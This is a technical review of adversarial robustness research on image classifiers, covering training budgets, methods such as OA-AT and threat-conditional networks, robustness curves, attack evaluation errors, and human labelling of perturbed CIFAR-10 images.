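Addepalli and colleagues trained a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10 with four methods, each at 8/255 and 16/255. Besides PGD training and TRADES, they used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's weights during training, and friendly adversarial training, which stops each attack early. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, with a gradient-based attack called GAMA, and with Square, a random search that uses no gradients.

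| Training method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% | 26.47% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% | 32.25% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% | 27.82% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% | 18.87% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.47% | 49.87% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
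| AWP | 16/255 | 71.63% | 40.55% | 15.92% | 24.16% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 84.36% | 48.14% | 15.18% | 25.07% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 75.27% | 47.34% | 22.93% | 29.47% |

Doubling the budget for PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Newer methods still lose clean accuracy as the budget grows. *SORA* (2026), which speeds up adversarial training with attacks that need less compute, reports clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 87.85% after training at 4/255, 79.90% at 8/255 and 67.66% at 16/255.

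The test budget can also reverse a ranking. TRADES at 8/255 beats PGD training at 16/255 when the test budget is 8/255 (49.42% against 46.21%), but loses to it under GAMA at 16/255 (19.27% against 26.73%). If GAMA has turned some frogs into deer, part of the PGD network's lead may come from answers of "frog" that are now wrong but still scored as correct. Its lead under Square is smaller, 32.25% against 27.82%. Addepalli and colleagues argue that Square does not change the correct label, because it does not follow the gradients of a robust network. If they are right, the smaller lead reflects a real difference in robustness.

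Changed labels cannot explain all the results in the table. TRADES and AWP networks trained at 16/255 did worse than their 8/255 versions even when tested at 16/255. That test counts the original label as correct, so the networks should have done better on it if their only problem were keeping that label after the correct one had changed. Something else in the training must also have gone wrong. Addepalli and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the training loss stops improving very early at large budgets, and that raising the budget gradually helps.

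### Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training

Addepalli and colleagues divide the images within the budget by how people would label them. The oracle-invariant set contains the images that keep their original label, and the oracle-sensitive set contains the rest. Ideally, a model would keep its answer on the first set and match people's labels on the second, with no required answer for images that people cannot label.

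Nobody can label every image during training, so their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training (OA-AT), uses two different attacks to approximate the two sets. For a maximum budget of 16/255, it works as follows:

1. The budget starts at 4/255 and stays there for the first quarter of training. It then rises steadily and reaches 16/255 in the last epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images).
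2. Until the budget reaches 12/255, training is close to ordinary TRADES with AWP. The network learns to classify the original images correctly and to give each perturbed image the same output as its original.
3. In the last quarter of training, two kinds of step alternate. One uses PGD to perturb the image x by up to 24/255, which gives a perturbation δ̂. It then clips δ̂ to the current budget and trains the network on the clipped version.
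4. The other kind of step maximizes L − λ × LPIPS, where L is the classification loss and LPIPS is the learned perceptual distance between the original and perturbed images. The penalty steers the attack away from large visible changes, and the network learns to give the result the same output as the original. The weight λ rises from 0 to 1.

In step 3, the images may have begun to change class, so the network learns a mixed target instead of its output on the original:

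target = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × f(x + δ̂)

Here f is the network's list of class probabilities, and α falls from 1 to 0.8. Suppose the network assigns the original picture probabilities of 90% frog and 10% deer, and the picture perturbed by 24/255 probabilities of 20% frog and 80% deer. When α is 0.8, the target for the picture in between is 76% frog and 24% deer, whereas ordinary TRADES would use 90% and 10%.

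This target roughly estimates how the label probabilities change as the image changes, which is what the self-consistent robust error requires. But it rarely trains the network to switch to "deer". If the network gives the original class a probability above 0.625 on the unperturbed picture, that class keeps the largest share of the target whatever happens at 24/255. OA-AT therefore makes the network less certain about a frog that is turning into a deer, which falls short of the stated ideal of following people's answer.

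On CIFAR-10, OA-AT was more robust than AWP at both test budgets, with almost the same clean accuracy. With a larger network, OA-AT's clean accuracy was 85.32%, compared with 85.36% for AWP, and its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 58.04%, compared with 56.17%. Under the combination of Square and another gradient-free attack at 16/255, its accuracy was 35.31%, compared with 30.87% for AWP. Training took about as long as AWP, a little over seven hours on one GPU for the small network.

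Versions of the method with some parts removed show where the improvement came from. All four rows below use the small network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | GAMA, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 | Square, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.47% | 50.06% | 19.66% | 28.51% |
| OA-AT with a fixed budget of 16/255, no LPIPS term, no mixed target | 71.64% | 47.59% | 25.91% | 31.75% |
| OA-AT with the rising budget, no LPIPS term, no mixed target | 77.16% | 50.49% | 24.93% | 32.01% |
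| Full OA-AT | 80.24% | 51.40% | 22.73% | 31.16% |

Clean accuracy is 8.6 points higher in the last row than in the second. The rising budget, which has nothing to do with labels, recovers 5.5 of those points, and the LPIPS term and the mixed target together recover the other 3.1. These two parts also lower accuracy under GAMA at 16/255 by 2.2 points. That drop could be a correct response to pictures that no longer show a frog, or a loss of robustness.

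Adding the two parts lowered the network's accuracy under Square by 0.9 points, though accuracy should have risen if they had made the network better at large label-preserving changes. On the larger network, removing only the LPIPS term barely changed accuracy under Square (36.68% against 36.93%). So the parts of OA-AT that deal with labels mainly help on unperturbed images and at 8/255, and most of OA-AT's advantage over AWP at 16/255 comes from other parts of the training.

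### The model as a substitute for people

OA-AT never asks people to label perturbed images. The new label in the mixed target comes from the network being trained, whose prediction Addepalli and colleagues call a proxy for the oracle's. They justify this by noting that attacks on robust networks tend to produce pictures that look like another class. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments confirmed that tendency, but changing people's answers took perturbations about twice as large as changing a robust network's. If the same ratio held on CIFAR-10, the network would often classify a picture as a deer at 24/255 when people still saw a frog, and the mixed target would train it to be less confident about pictures that people find clear. The prediction has a weight of only 0.2 in the target, which limits this effect.

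The evidence for the LPIPS term is partly circular. Addepalli and colleagues assumed that attacks on an adversarially trained network change the label and that attacks on an ordinary network do not. They found that LPIPS separates these two sets of attacks well when an adversarially trained network supplies the activations, but not when AlexNet does. An attack on an adversarially trained network is designed to disturb the activations of such a network, so LPIPS computed from those activations should be large whether or not people see a new object. This effect does not apply when AlexNet supplies the activations.

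They also prove that the attack preserves the label if λ is large enough. The proof assumes that the robust network's activations change a lot whenever the label people give changes, but that is what needs to be shown. Even without this assumption, a large enough λ would leave the image almost unchanged.

Addepalli and colleagues also assume that perturbations up to 12/255 are imperceptible, so OA-AT uses the original label throughout the first three-quarters of training. But Redgrave and Czajka found that people notice most attacks even at 8/255, so trusting the label at 12/255 requires a reason other than invisibility.

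An ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 can darken one side of an edge and brighten the other, which erases a brightness difference of up to 32/255. A pale animal on a pale background can therefore vanish, while a black cat on snow stays visible. In the examples Addepalli and colleagues show, low-contrast images change class at smaller budgets. They sorted the test images by contrast and found that OA-AT's advantage over AWP grew with contrast, which offers some indirect support for the idea that OA-AT gained robustness mainly where labels are stable. For SVHN, whose house numbers often have low contrast, they considered perturbations imperceptible only up to 4/255, half the budget that Yang and colleagues used.

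Asking people during training would be expensive. In the last quarter of a 110-epoch run, the two attacks produce about 1.35 million perturbed images. At the earlier estimate of £216 for 6,000 answers, ten answers per image would cost nearly £500,000. Researchers could not collect the answers in advance either, because each attack depends on the network's current weights.

It would be practical to have people label a sample of 300 images from the 24/255 attack and 300 from the LPIPS attack. The proxies would be sound if most of the first group had changed class and very few of the second had. Addepalli and colleagues report no such check.

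### A separate training budget for each image

OA-AT uses the same budget for every image at a given point in training. Other methods set a separate budget for each image, so that ambiguous images get smaller budgets than clear ones.

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, start from a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird that a perturbation within 8/255 can turn into a deer. They conclude that no model can keep its label constant around every image, because the balls around images of different classes overlap. The images in the dataset are too far apart for their balls to overlap, but the ball around a bird can contain a picture of a deer that is not in the dataset, and a model that labels the whole ball "bird" would mislabel that deer.

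Their method begins with about ten epochs at a uniform budget. After that, it adjusts each image's budget ε_i once per epoch with PGD:

- If the network still gives the right label at ε_i + γ, where γ is a small step, the budget rises by γ.
- If the network fails there but succeeds at ε_i, the budget stays the same.
- If it fails at ε_i too, the budget falls by γ.

The method then averages the result with the previous value to avoid sudden jumps. If the network misclassifies an image before any perturbation, the method trains on the original image.

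With a large network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 86.85% to 91.34%, and accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack at 8/255 rose from 44.84% to 46.54%. With a smaller network, clean accuracy rose by 4 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.2. ImageNet showed a clearer trade-off against a network trained at a fixed 16/255. Clean accuracy rose from 50.99% to 62.71%, and accuracy at a test budget of 4/255 from 50.89% to 61.52%, but accuracy at 16/255 fell from 35.82% to 22.72%. (The ImageNet attacks aimed at a randomly chosen class, which is easier to resist than the usual test.)

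Balaji and colleagues write that a budget is too big if PGD finds an image with a different class label. But the label in this rule is the network's prediction, and a wrong prediction on a perturbed image of a bird usually means that the network made a mistake.

In the one-dimensional example, the true label changes from 0 to 1 at x = 0, but the model's answer changes at x = 0.05. The input x = −0.03 has the label 0 and must move by 0.08 before the model's answer changes, so its budget grows to about 0.08. The model then learns to answer 0 up to x = 0.05, even where the true label is 1. The input x = 0.08 could safely have a budget of almost 0.08, but the model's answer changes after a move of 0.03, so its budget shrinks to about 0.03. Both budgets end at the model's mistaken boundary and tend to keep it there. With one dimension and plenty of data, ordinary examples between 0 and 0.05 would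 correct the mistake, but few photographs lie between a given bird and a deer, so a similar mistake in an image model is less likely to be corrected.

Balaji and colleagues show that images with small budgets often look ambiguous and visibly change class at 16/255, while those with large budgets look clear. This suggests that some of the same images are hard for both the network and people, but the only evidence is a selection of images that the researchers judged themselves.

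Other methods for setting individual budgets also depend on the model:

- Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, set the budget to the image's distance from the classifier's own decision boundary, and train on the shortest perturbation that crosses it in order to push the boundary away.
- Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, also find a perturbation just past the boundary. They cut any that is longer than the average down to the average, then shrink them all by 10%. Lengths of 1, 2 and 6 have an average of 3, so they become 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7.
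- Friendly adversarial training stops the attack after the model has misclassified the image a set number of times, and raises that number as training goes on.
- *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) sets the radius from how vulnerable the model is on the unperturbed image, because the same perturbation raises the loss more on an image that already has a high loss.
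- *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) ranks images by the model's confidence and uses the ranking to assign budgets from 4/255 to 12/255.

None of these rules checks whether people would still give the original label. Xie and colleagues come closest to raising this problem when they warn that attacks without a limit produce examples far beyond the correct boundary, especially while the network's own boundary is shifting. Their cut-off removes the most extreme cases, but the average distance it uses is again measured to the model's boundary.

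The methods can still be useful. In the first table, friendly adversarial training at 16/255 had 10 points more clean accuracy than PGD training and 4 points less accuracy under GAMA at 16/255. But the methods' budgets aren't estimates of ε*(x). The adaptive robust loss of Chowdhury and Urner avoids the circularity by taking its radii from labelled data, though on image datasets those radii are far too large.

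### Relaxing the target while keeping the label

Two recent methods from overlapping teams are based on the suspicion that adversarial training enforces too much consistency. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) call it "overstrict" to put every perturbed image in its original class. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways and found that up to 40% of attacked images fooled all of them.

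The four networks had the same design and training images, so they could easily share weaknesses. Their shared failures on 40% of the images therefore do not show that all those images had changed class. Even if Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of about 10% applied to these attacks, changed labels would account for at most a quarter of the shared failures.

Their method, DUCAT, adds a "dummy" class for each original class. It trains the network to assign clean pictures of frogs mainly to "frog" and perturbed ones mainly to "dummy frog", and the final step converts "dummy frog" back to "frog". The network no longer has to represent clean and perturbed pictures in the same way, but its answer for a perturbed frog is still meant to be "frog". If the perturbation has made the picture show a deer, that answer is wrong, just as it is in ordinary adversarial training.

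The dummy classes also made robust accuracy look too high on AutoAttack, the standard test. AutoAttack tries to push the true class's score below that of some other class. Against DUCAT, the easiest other class is the dummy twin, which the final step converts back to the right answer. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that lowers the scores of the true class and its twin together. It reduced the measured robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defence on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 58.61% to 29.52%. That is far below the 48.58% for plain PGD training in Addepalli and colleagues' table, so most of the apparent gain came from a weak attack.

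Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, relax the consistency in another way. In a network trained with PGD, they found that perturbed images that fooled the network changed its output scores less than those that did not. They infer that the network has learned to treat these perturbations as noise and to ignore information in them that could help it place its boundary. But the pattern could also be a selection effect, because an image that starts close to the boundary needs only a small change to cross it.

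Their remedy is to make the network's response grow in proportion to the perturbation. If Δ is the perturbation that the attack found and h is the network's internal representation, then for every fraction a between 0 and 1 they want

‖h(x + aΔ) − h(x)‖ = a × ‖h(x + Δ) − h(x)‖

Wang and Liu add a condition to ordinary adversarial training. When an image is halfway to its perturbed version, its representation should have moved half as far as it does for the full perturbation. This suits an image of a frog that gradually turns into a deer better than a constant response does, but the training still requires the model to give the fully perturbed image its original label.

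### Making the budget an input

All the methods so far fix the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy during training. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, let the user choose it afterwards. Their threat-conditional network (TCN) takes the budget ε as a second input. A small added network converts ε into a scale and a shift for each channel of the main network's activations F(x):

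(1 + Γ(ε)) × F(x) + B(ε)

During training, the attacker's budget varies among 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, with extra weight on 0, and the network receives the matching ε. The additions increase the parameter count by 4.6%.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.09% | 0.00% |
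| PGD training at 8/255 | 84.07% | 43.10% |
| TCN, input set to 0 | 93.85% | 11.68% |
| TCN, input set to 8/255 | 87.44% | 45.16% |

Hou and Liu emphasize the version whose budget input always matches the attack, which scores 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255. A deployed system could not achieve both scores, because the attacker's budget would be unknown. A fairer comparison fixes the input at 8/255, and the network still beats PGD training by about 3 points on clean images and 2 points at 8/255. Hou and Liu leave the case of an unknown budget to future work.

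The advantage did not hold on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. The larger TCN scored 21.82% at 8/255, while PGD training at that budget scored 39.61%.

TCN does not address perturbations that change the label. Every perturbed image keeps its original label in training, and the main image experiments stop at 8/255. But TCN could make a mistaken budget easier to correct. If a human study later found that 8/255 changes too many labels and that 4/255 is safe, the user could lower the budget input without retraining. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the small TCN scored 66.36%, slightly above the 65.51% of a network trained only for that budget. However, TCN would keep whatever it had learned from wrongly labelled images at 8/255, because all the settings share the same main network.

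## Reporting robustness across several budgets

Suppose a human study finds that CIFAR-10 labels stay correct only up to a budget of 4/255. Most published scores for these images use 8/255, so they don't measure how the same models would do at 4/255 or which would rank first. The ranking can change with the budget, as it did when a TRADES network and a PGD-trained one swapped places between 8/255 and 16/255.

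A robustness curve avoids this problem by plotting robust accuracy against ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed it as a replacement for scores at a single budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) looked at 22 robustness papers from three recent conferences. Twelve gave results for only one budget, five for a few and five for a wide range.

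They also drew curves for small CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had published. The table gives robust accuracy at three ℓ∞ budgets.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

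Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three budgets are common in the literature, so a researcher could justify either conclusion.

A curve can also show that a model fits its training budget too closely. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the curves of networks trained with a budget of 0.1 changed slope near that value. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just far enough to pass a test at that budget.

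### Finding the smallest successful change

PGD searches within a fixed budget, so each run gives one point on the curve. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model wrong:

d(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ y }

where x + δ must be a valid image. If the model already misclassifies x, then d(x) = 0. The model withstands every attack within ε exactly when d(x) is greater than ε, so

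robust accuracy at ε = share of test images with d(x) > ε

After one attack on each image, the tester can sort the distances and read off the whole curve. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester needs a new run for every budget or, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests, a binary search for each image.

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned one of AutoAttack's versions of PGD into a minimum-norm attack. The attack uses the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary and takes PGD steps within that radius. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure, it expands the radius. These adjustments get smaller over time.

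An attack may not find the smallest successful change, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on d(x), and the measured curve can lie above the true curve but not below it.

The distance d(x) measures for the model what ε*(x) measures for people. If the true d(x) is greater than ε*(x), the model still gives the original label to some image that people have relabelled. A larger d(x) is therefore better only up to ε*(x).

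### Two models whose curves cross

Suppose a tester attacks two models on the same five images and finds these smallest successful changes, in units of 1/255.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 7.8 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 20 | 8.4 |

Counting the distances above each budget gives the two curves.

| Budget (× 1/255) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
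|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Model A looks twice as robust as model B at a budget of 8/255, but at 12/255 model A fails on every image, while model B still classifies 40% of them correctly.

Averaging over all budgets does not settle which model is more robust. An image with distance d adds to the accuracy at every budget from 0 up to d, so the area under the accuracy curve equals the average distance. Model B has the higher average distance (8.4 versus 7.8), but model A has the higher median distance (9 versus 5).

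Suppose a human study supports budgets up to 12/255 and no further. People may no longer give the original label after larger changes, so the tester has reason to count every distance above 12 as 12, including model B's distances of 14 and 20. Model B's average then falls to 6.4, while model A's stays at 7.8. Model B has the higher average only if the tester trusts the labels beyond 17/255.

A tester should compare models only over the range of budgets that the human evidence supports, and mark the end of that range on the plot. The rest of the curve is still worth drawing because it helps check the attack.

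### How good the attacks are

The accuracy of a curve depends on the attack used to compute it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It gave each attack the same limit on queries (forward or backward passes through the model). It also kept the best perturbation each attack found, whereas many implementations return the last one.

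Nobody knows the true smallest distances, so AttackBench takes the shortest distance that any attack found for each image. It then scores each attack by

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − area of this attack) / (ρ₀ε₀ − area of the best distances)

where ρ₀ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero, and the areas are those under the curves up to ε₀. For model A, ρ₀ε₀ is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 and the best area is 7.8. An attack that found a distance of 10 instead of 9 for images 2 and 3 would have an area of 8.2 and an optimality of 60%.

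The same attack can score very differently in different libraries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that one library's version of the self-adjusting PGD attack had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while another's had 26%. The paper says such gaps often come from details like the loss function or the number of restarts. The AttackBench team also found five programming errors in attack code.

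Different attacks succeed on different images, so testers should combine their results image by image. If one attack fools half of the images and a second fools the other half, either one alone gives a robust accuracy of 50% when the true figure is zero.

Scionis and colleagues built such combinations of minimum-norm attacks. Their method repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the combined optimality most per query. They chose the combinations using 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combination's optimality matched or beat AutoAttack's on all 13 test models for ℓ1, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

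At the single budgets normally used for AutoAttack, the combination matched or beat it on only 5 of the 13 models in ℓ∞, although the average difference was just 0.2 points. In ℓ2, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 and lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.5 points on average. A tester who needs only the ℓ∞ score at 8/255 has little reason to switch from AutoAttack.

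Model rankings changed a lot with the budget. Across the ℓ2 budgets tested, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places. Across the ℓ∞ budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement probably means little, because many models have nearly equal scores when the budget is very large.

Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank models without choosing a budget. They take the largest distance that any model in the pool achieved on each image. A model's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the curve of those largest distances. For models A and B, the largest distances are 0, 9, 9, 14 and 20, which average 10.4. Model A's DOI is 75% and model B's is 81%.

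The DOI removes the choice of budget by counting all budgets, including those at which labels change. The CIFAR-10 model with the highest ℓ∞ DOI, 87.7%, has a robust accuracy of 66.7% at 8/255, while two models with DOIs of about 84% reach nearly 68%. The first model must be more robust than those two at some other budgets, but the DOI does not show whether people's labels still hold at those budgets. The first model also ranks 13th, 14th and 16th out of 20 in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2, so results for one norm, like results at one budget, are an incomplete measure of robustness.

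Scionis and colleagues also suggest a way to save computation. More queries can only lower a curve, so the tester can reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. This is sensible in practice, but it doesn't prove that the new model's true curve is lower, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve too.

### Larger distances and human vision

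Feng, Linsley and colleagues (2025) used minimum-norm attacks in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness* to test whether progress on ImageNet has also made models more robust. They measured the size of the smallest change that fooled a model and how much that change targeted the pixels people rely on to recognize the object.

As models became more accurate on ImageNet, fooling them took larger changes to the image, but those changes were less and less aligned with the features that matter to people. The newer models therefore look better if only the size of the change is measured.

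Adversarial training improved both measures, as did harmonization, which trains a model to rely on the same parts of a picture as people do. Harmonized models also kept their ImageNet accuracy. People did not relabel the perturbed pictures, so the study cannot show whether any of the larger distances exceed ε*(x). It does show that two models with the same curve can fail for very different reasons.

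### Checking that a curve is possible

True robust accuracy can never rise with ε, because every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. Some measured curves do rise, which means the attack has failed.

Large budgets also limit robust accuracy. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture the same uniform grey, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1, which covers the whole pixel range, the attacker can replace the picture with any other. Robust accuracy must then be zero, unless the model gives every possible picture the same answer.

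*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the curve of accuracy against budget until accuracy reaches zero. It also notes that noise of 0.2, or 51/255, makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognizable. Results at budgets that large are useful for testing the attack, but they aren't a fair measure of the model's robustness.

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an ImageNet model that passes. Its robust accuracy fell by more than 25% when the budget rose from 4/255 to 8/255, and reached zero at 16/255. The paper also checked whether the attack had run long enough. Accuracy was 48.7% after 5 PGD steps, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, so more steps would probably have changed little.

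### Ballots that seemed safer under a stronger attack

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. They attacked 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each network had classified correctly. They ran the attack with both cross-entropy, the usual loss, and the difference between the network's raw scores for the two classes.

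| Network and loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16, score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, VGG-16's measured accuracy rose from 0% to 45.3% when the attacker could change every pixel completely, and ResNet-20's rose almost from the start. Neither increase can reflect a real gain in robustness.

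The cause was a rounding failure that AutoAttack's designers had guarded against. For one image, ResNet-20 gave the two classes raw scores of 49.2 and −48.6, so far apart that the computer rounded the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0. This made the cross-entropy gradient zero. The networks had only ordinary training, so the problem can also occur in undefended models.

Someone who saw only the 16.8% for ResNet-20 at 4/255 would have had no reason to doubt it, because the problem was visible only at larger budgets. An impossible value at one budget means that the tester must repeat the test with a different attack. The values at other budgets may still be correct, since the two losses for VGG-16 agree closely up to 64/255.

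Accuracy can also rise with the budget when there is no numerical fault. When Mahmood and colleagues printed and scanned the attacked ballots, two networks did better at some larger budgets than at smaller ones. The attack had not accounted for the noise that the printer and scanner added. Those curves show accuracy against one attack on printed ballots, not worst-case accuracy.

The ballots also show that even a high robust accuracy may not be enough. Mahmood and colleagues considered a race with a two-point margin that 12% of voters leave blank. If an attacker alters every ballot and the network misreads 10% of the altered bubbles, the trailing candidate can win by half a point. (They assume that 30% of voters whose ballots show two votes as a result submit them anyway.)

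### Perturbations that grew past the budget

These checks reveal attacks that are too weak. An attack that exceeds its budget can pass all of them, because accuracy falls as expected.

This happened in tests of a 2024 defence called Ensemble everything everywhere. The defence copies a picture at several resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of a network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, its public version kept about 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. In November 2024, researchers reported an attack that reduced its accuracy to almost zero.

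Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two creators, could not reproduce this with code that tracked the size of the perturbations. He explains why in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025). The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its own change to 8/255 but started from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the changes added up. Fort measured total changes of 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds the total could reach 160/255.

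At 160/255, an attacker can turn any picture grey, so almost any classifier would score near zero on CIFAR-100. The original result therefore gave no information about robustness at 8/255.

The researchers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and corrected their report, adding results from a second team. The new version, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), builds up a properly bounded attack in steps. The table gives accuracy at 8/255.

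| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a simplified copy of the defence | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The simplified copy takes a plain average of the layers' predictions instead of using the defence's own way of combining them, which had hidden the useful gradients. Taking the better of this attack and the second team's attack lowers the figures slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

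The main criticism, that the defence is far less robust than AutoAttack suggested, still holds after the correction, though the defence's accuracy is not zero. The figures come from only 100 images per dataset, so the choice of images alone gives the 13.6% a standard error of about 3.4 points.

Fort ran a separate attack, limited to 8/255, on a stronger version that uses all 54 layers of its network. The preliminary accuracy on CIFAR-100 was above 20%. This does not contradict the 13.6%, because the models and attacks both differed. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models from the original paper because their creators had not released them.

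Saving the final pictures to disk and checking them with a separate program would have caught the error. Zhang and colleagues did this for the corrected attack, evaluating the saved pictures against the original data and the original defence. A tester can use such a program to confirm that every picture is within ε of its unmodified original. People in a labelling study would also need to see these saved pictures.

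### Pictures that fooled the model and the audience

Fort looked at the pictures that fooled the stronger version and found that the changes often made sense to people too. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, Fort showed the audience two of these pictures, both changed by no more than 8/255. The attack had changed the model's answer from "house" to "road" on one and from "sea" to "mountain" on the other. Most of the audience, choosing from a short list of classes, gave the same wrong answers as the model.

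Fort concludes that some successful attacks at 8/255 change what the picture shows, and that benchmarks should not treat all of them as failures of the model. The demonstration is weak evidence of how often this happens, because Fort chose the two pictures and a short list of answers can make people agree with a model more than they otherwise would. The note also does not report answers for the unmodified pictures, which may have been hard to recognize at 32 × 32 pixels.

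In some of Zhang and colleagues' examples, such as a cat that the attack turned towards "dog", the perturbation clearly resembles the new class, but in others it does not. They also warn that a defence that produces recognizable perturbations is not necessarily robust, since this one still lost most of its accuracy.

Still, if viewers who weren't rushed and could choose from a full list of classes also called the first picture a road, ε*(x) for that house would be at most 8/255.

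## Correcting benchmark scores for images whose label has changed

If an attack at 8/255 fools a CIFAR-10 model on a quarter of the test images, the standard score counts all of them as mistakes. People may also misname some of these images, like the two that Fort showed to a lecture audience. Bartoldson and colleagues labelled every attacked image that fooled one of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, then recalculated the model's score without the images that no longer fitted their labels.

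### Labelling the images that fooled the model

They had trained the model themselves, mostly on computer-generated images. It has 366 million parameters and classifies 93.68% of the unmodified test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy is 73.71%, so it fails on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images.

Three members of the team labelled all 2,629 attacked images in batches of 100, at their own pace over several days. For each image they chose one of the ten classes, with no "cannot tell" option, and rated their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the original version of each image, after the attacked one. GPT-4 labelled the attacked images as a fourth participant.

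On average, the three people named about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and GPT-4 named 44%. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. A single correct answer with low confidence was not enough, because unsure people still guessed right fairly often. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

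The team divided the invalid images into two kinds. About 284 of them (39%) were deceptive, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other 443 or so were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

If the three labellers are typical of people, the deceptive images show that ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for at least 2.8% of the test set. The ambiguous images are closer to having no label, so most of them provide little information about ε*(x).

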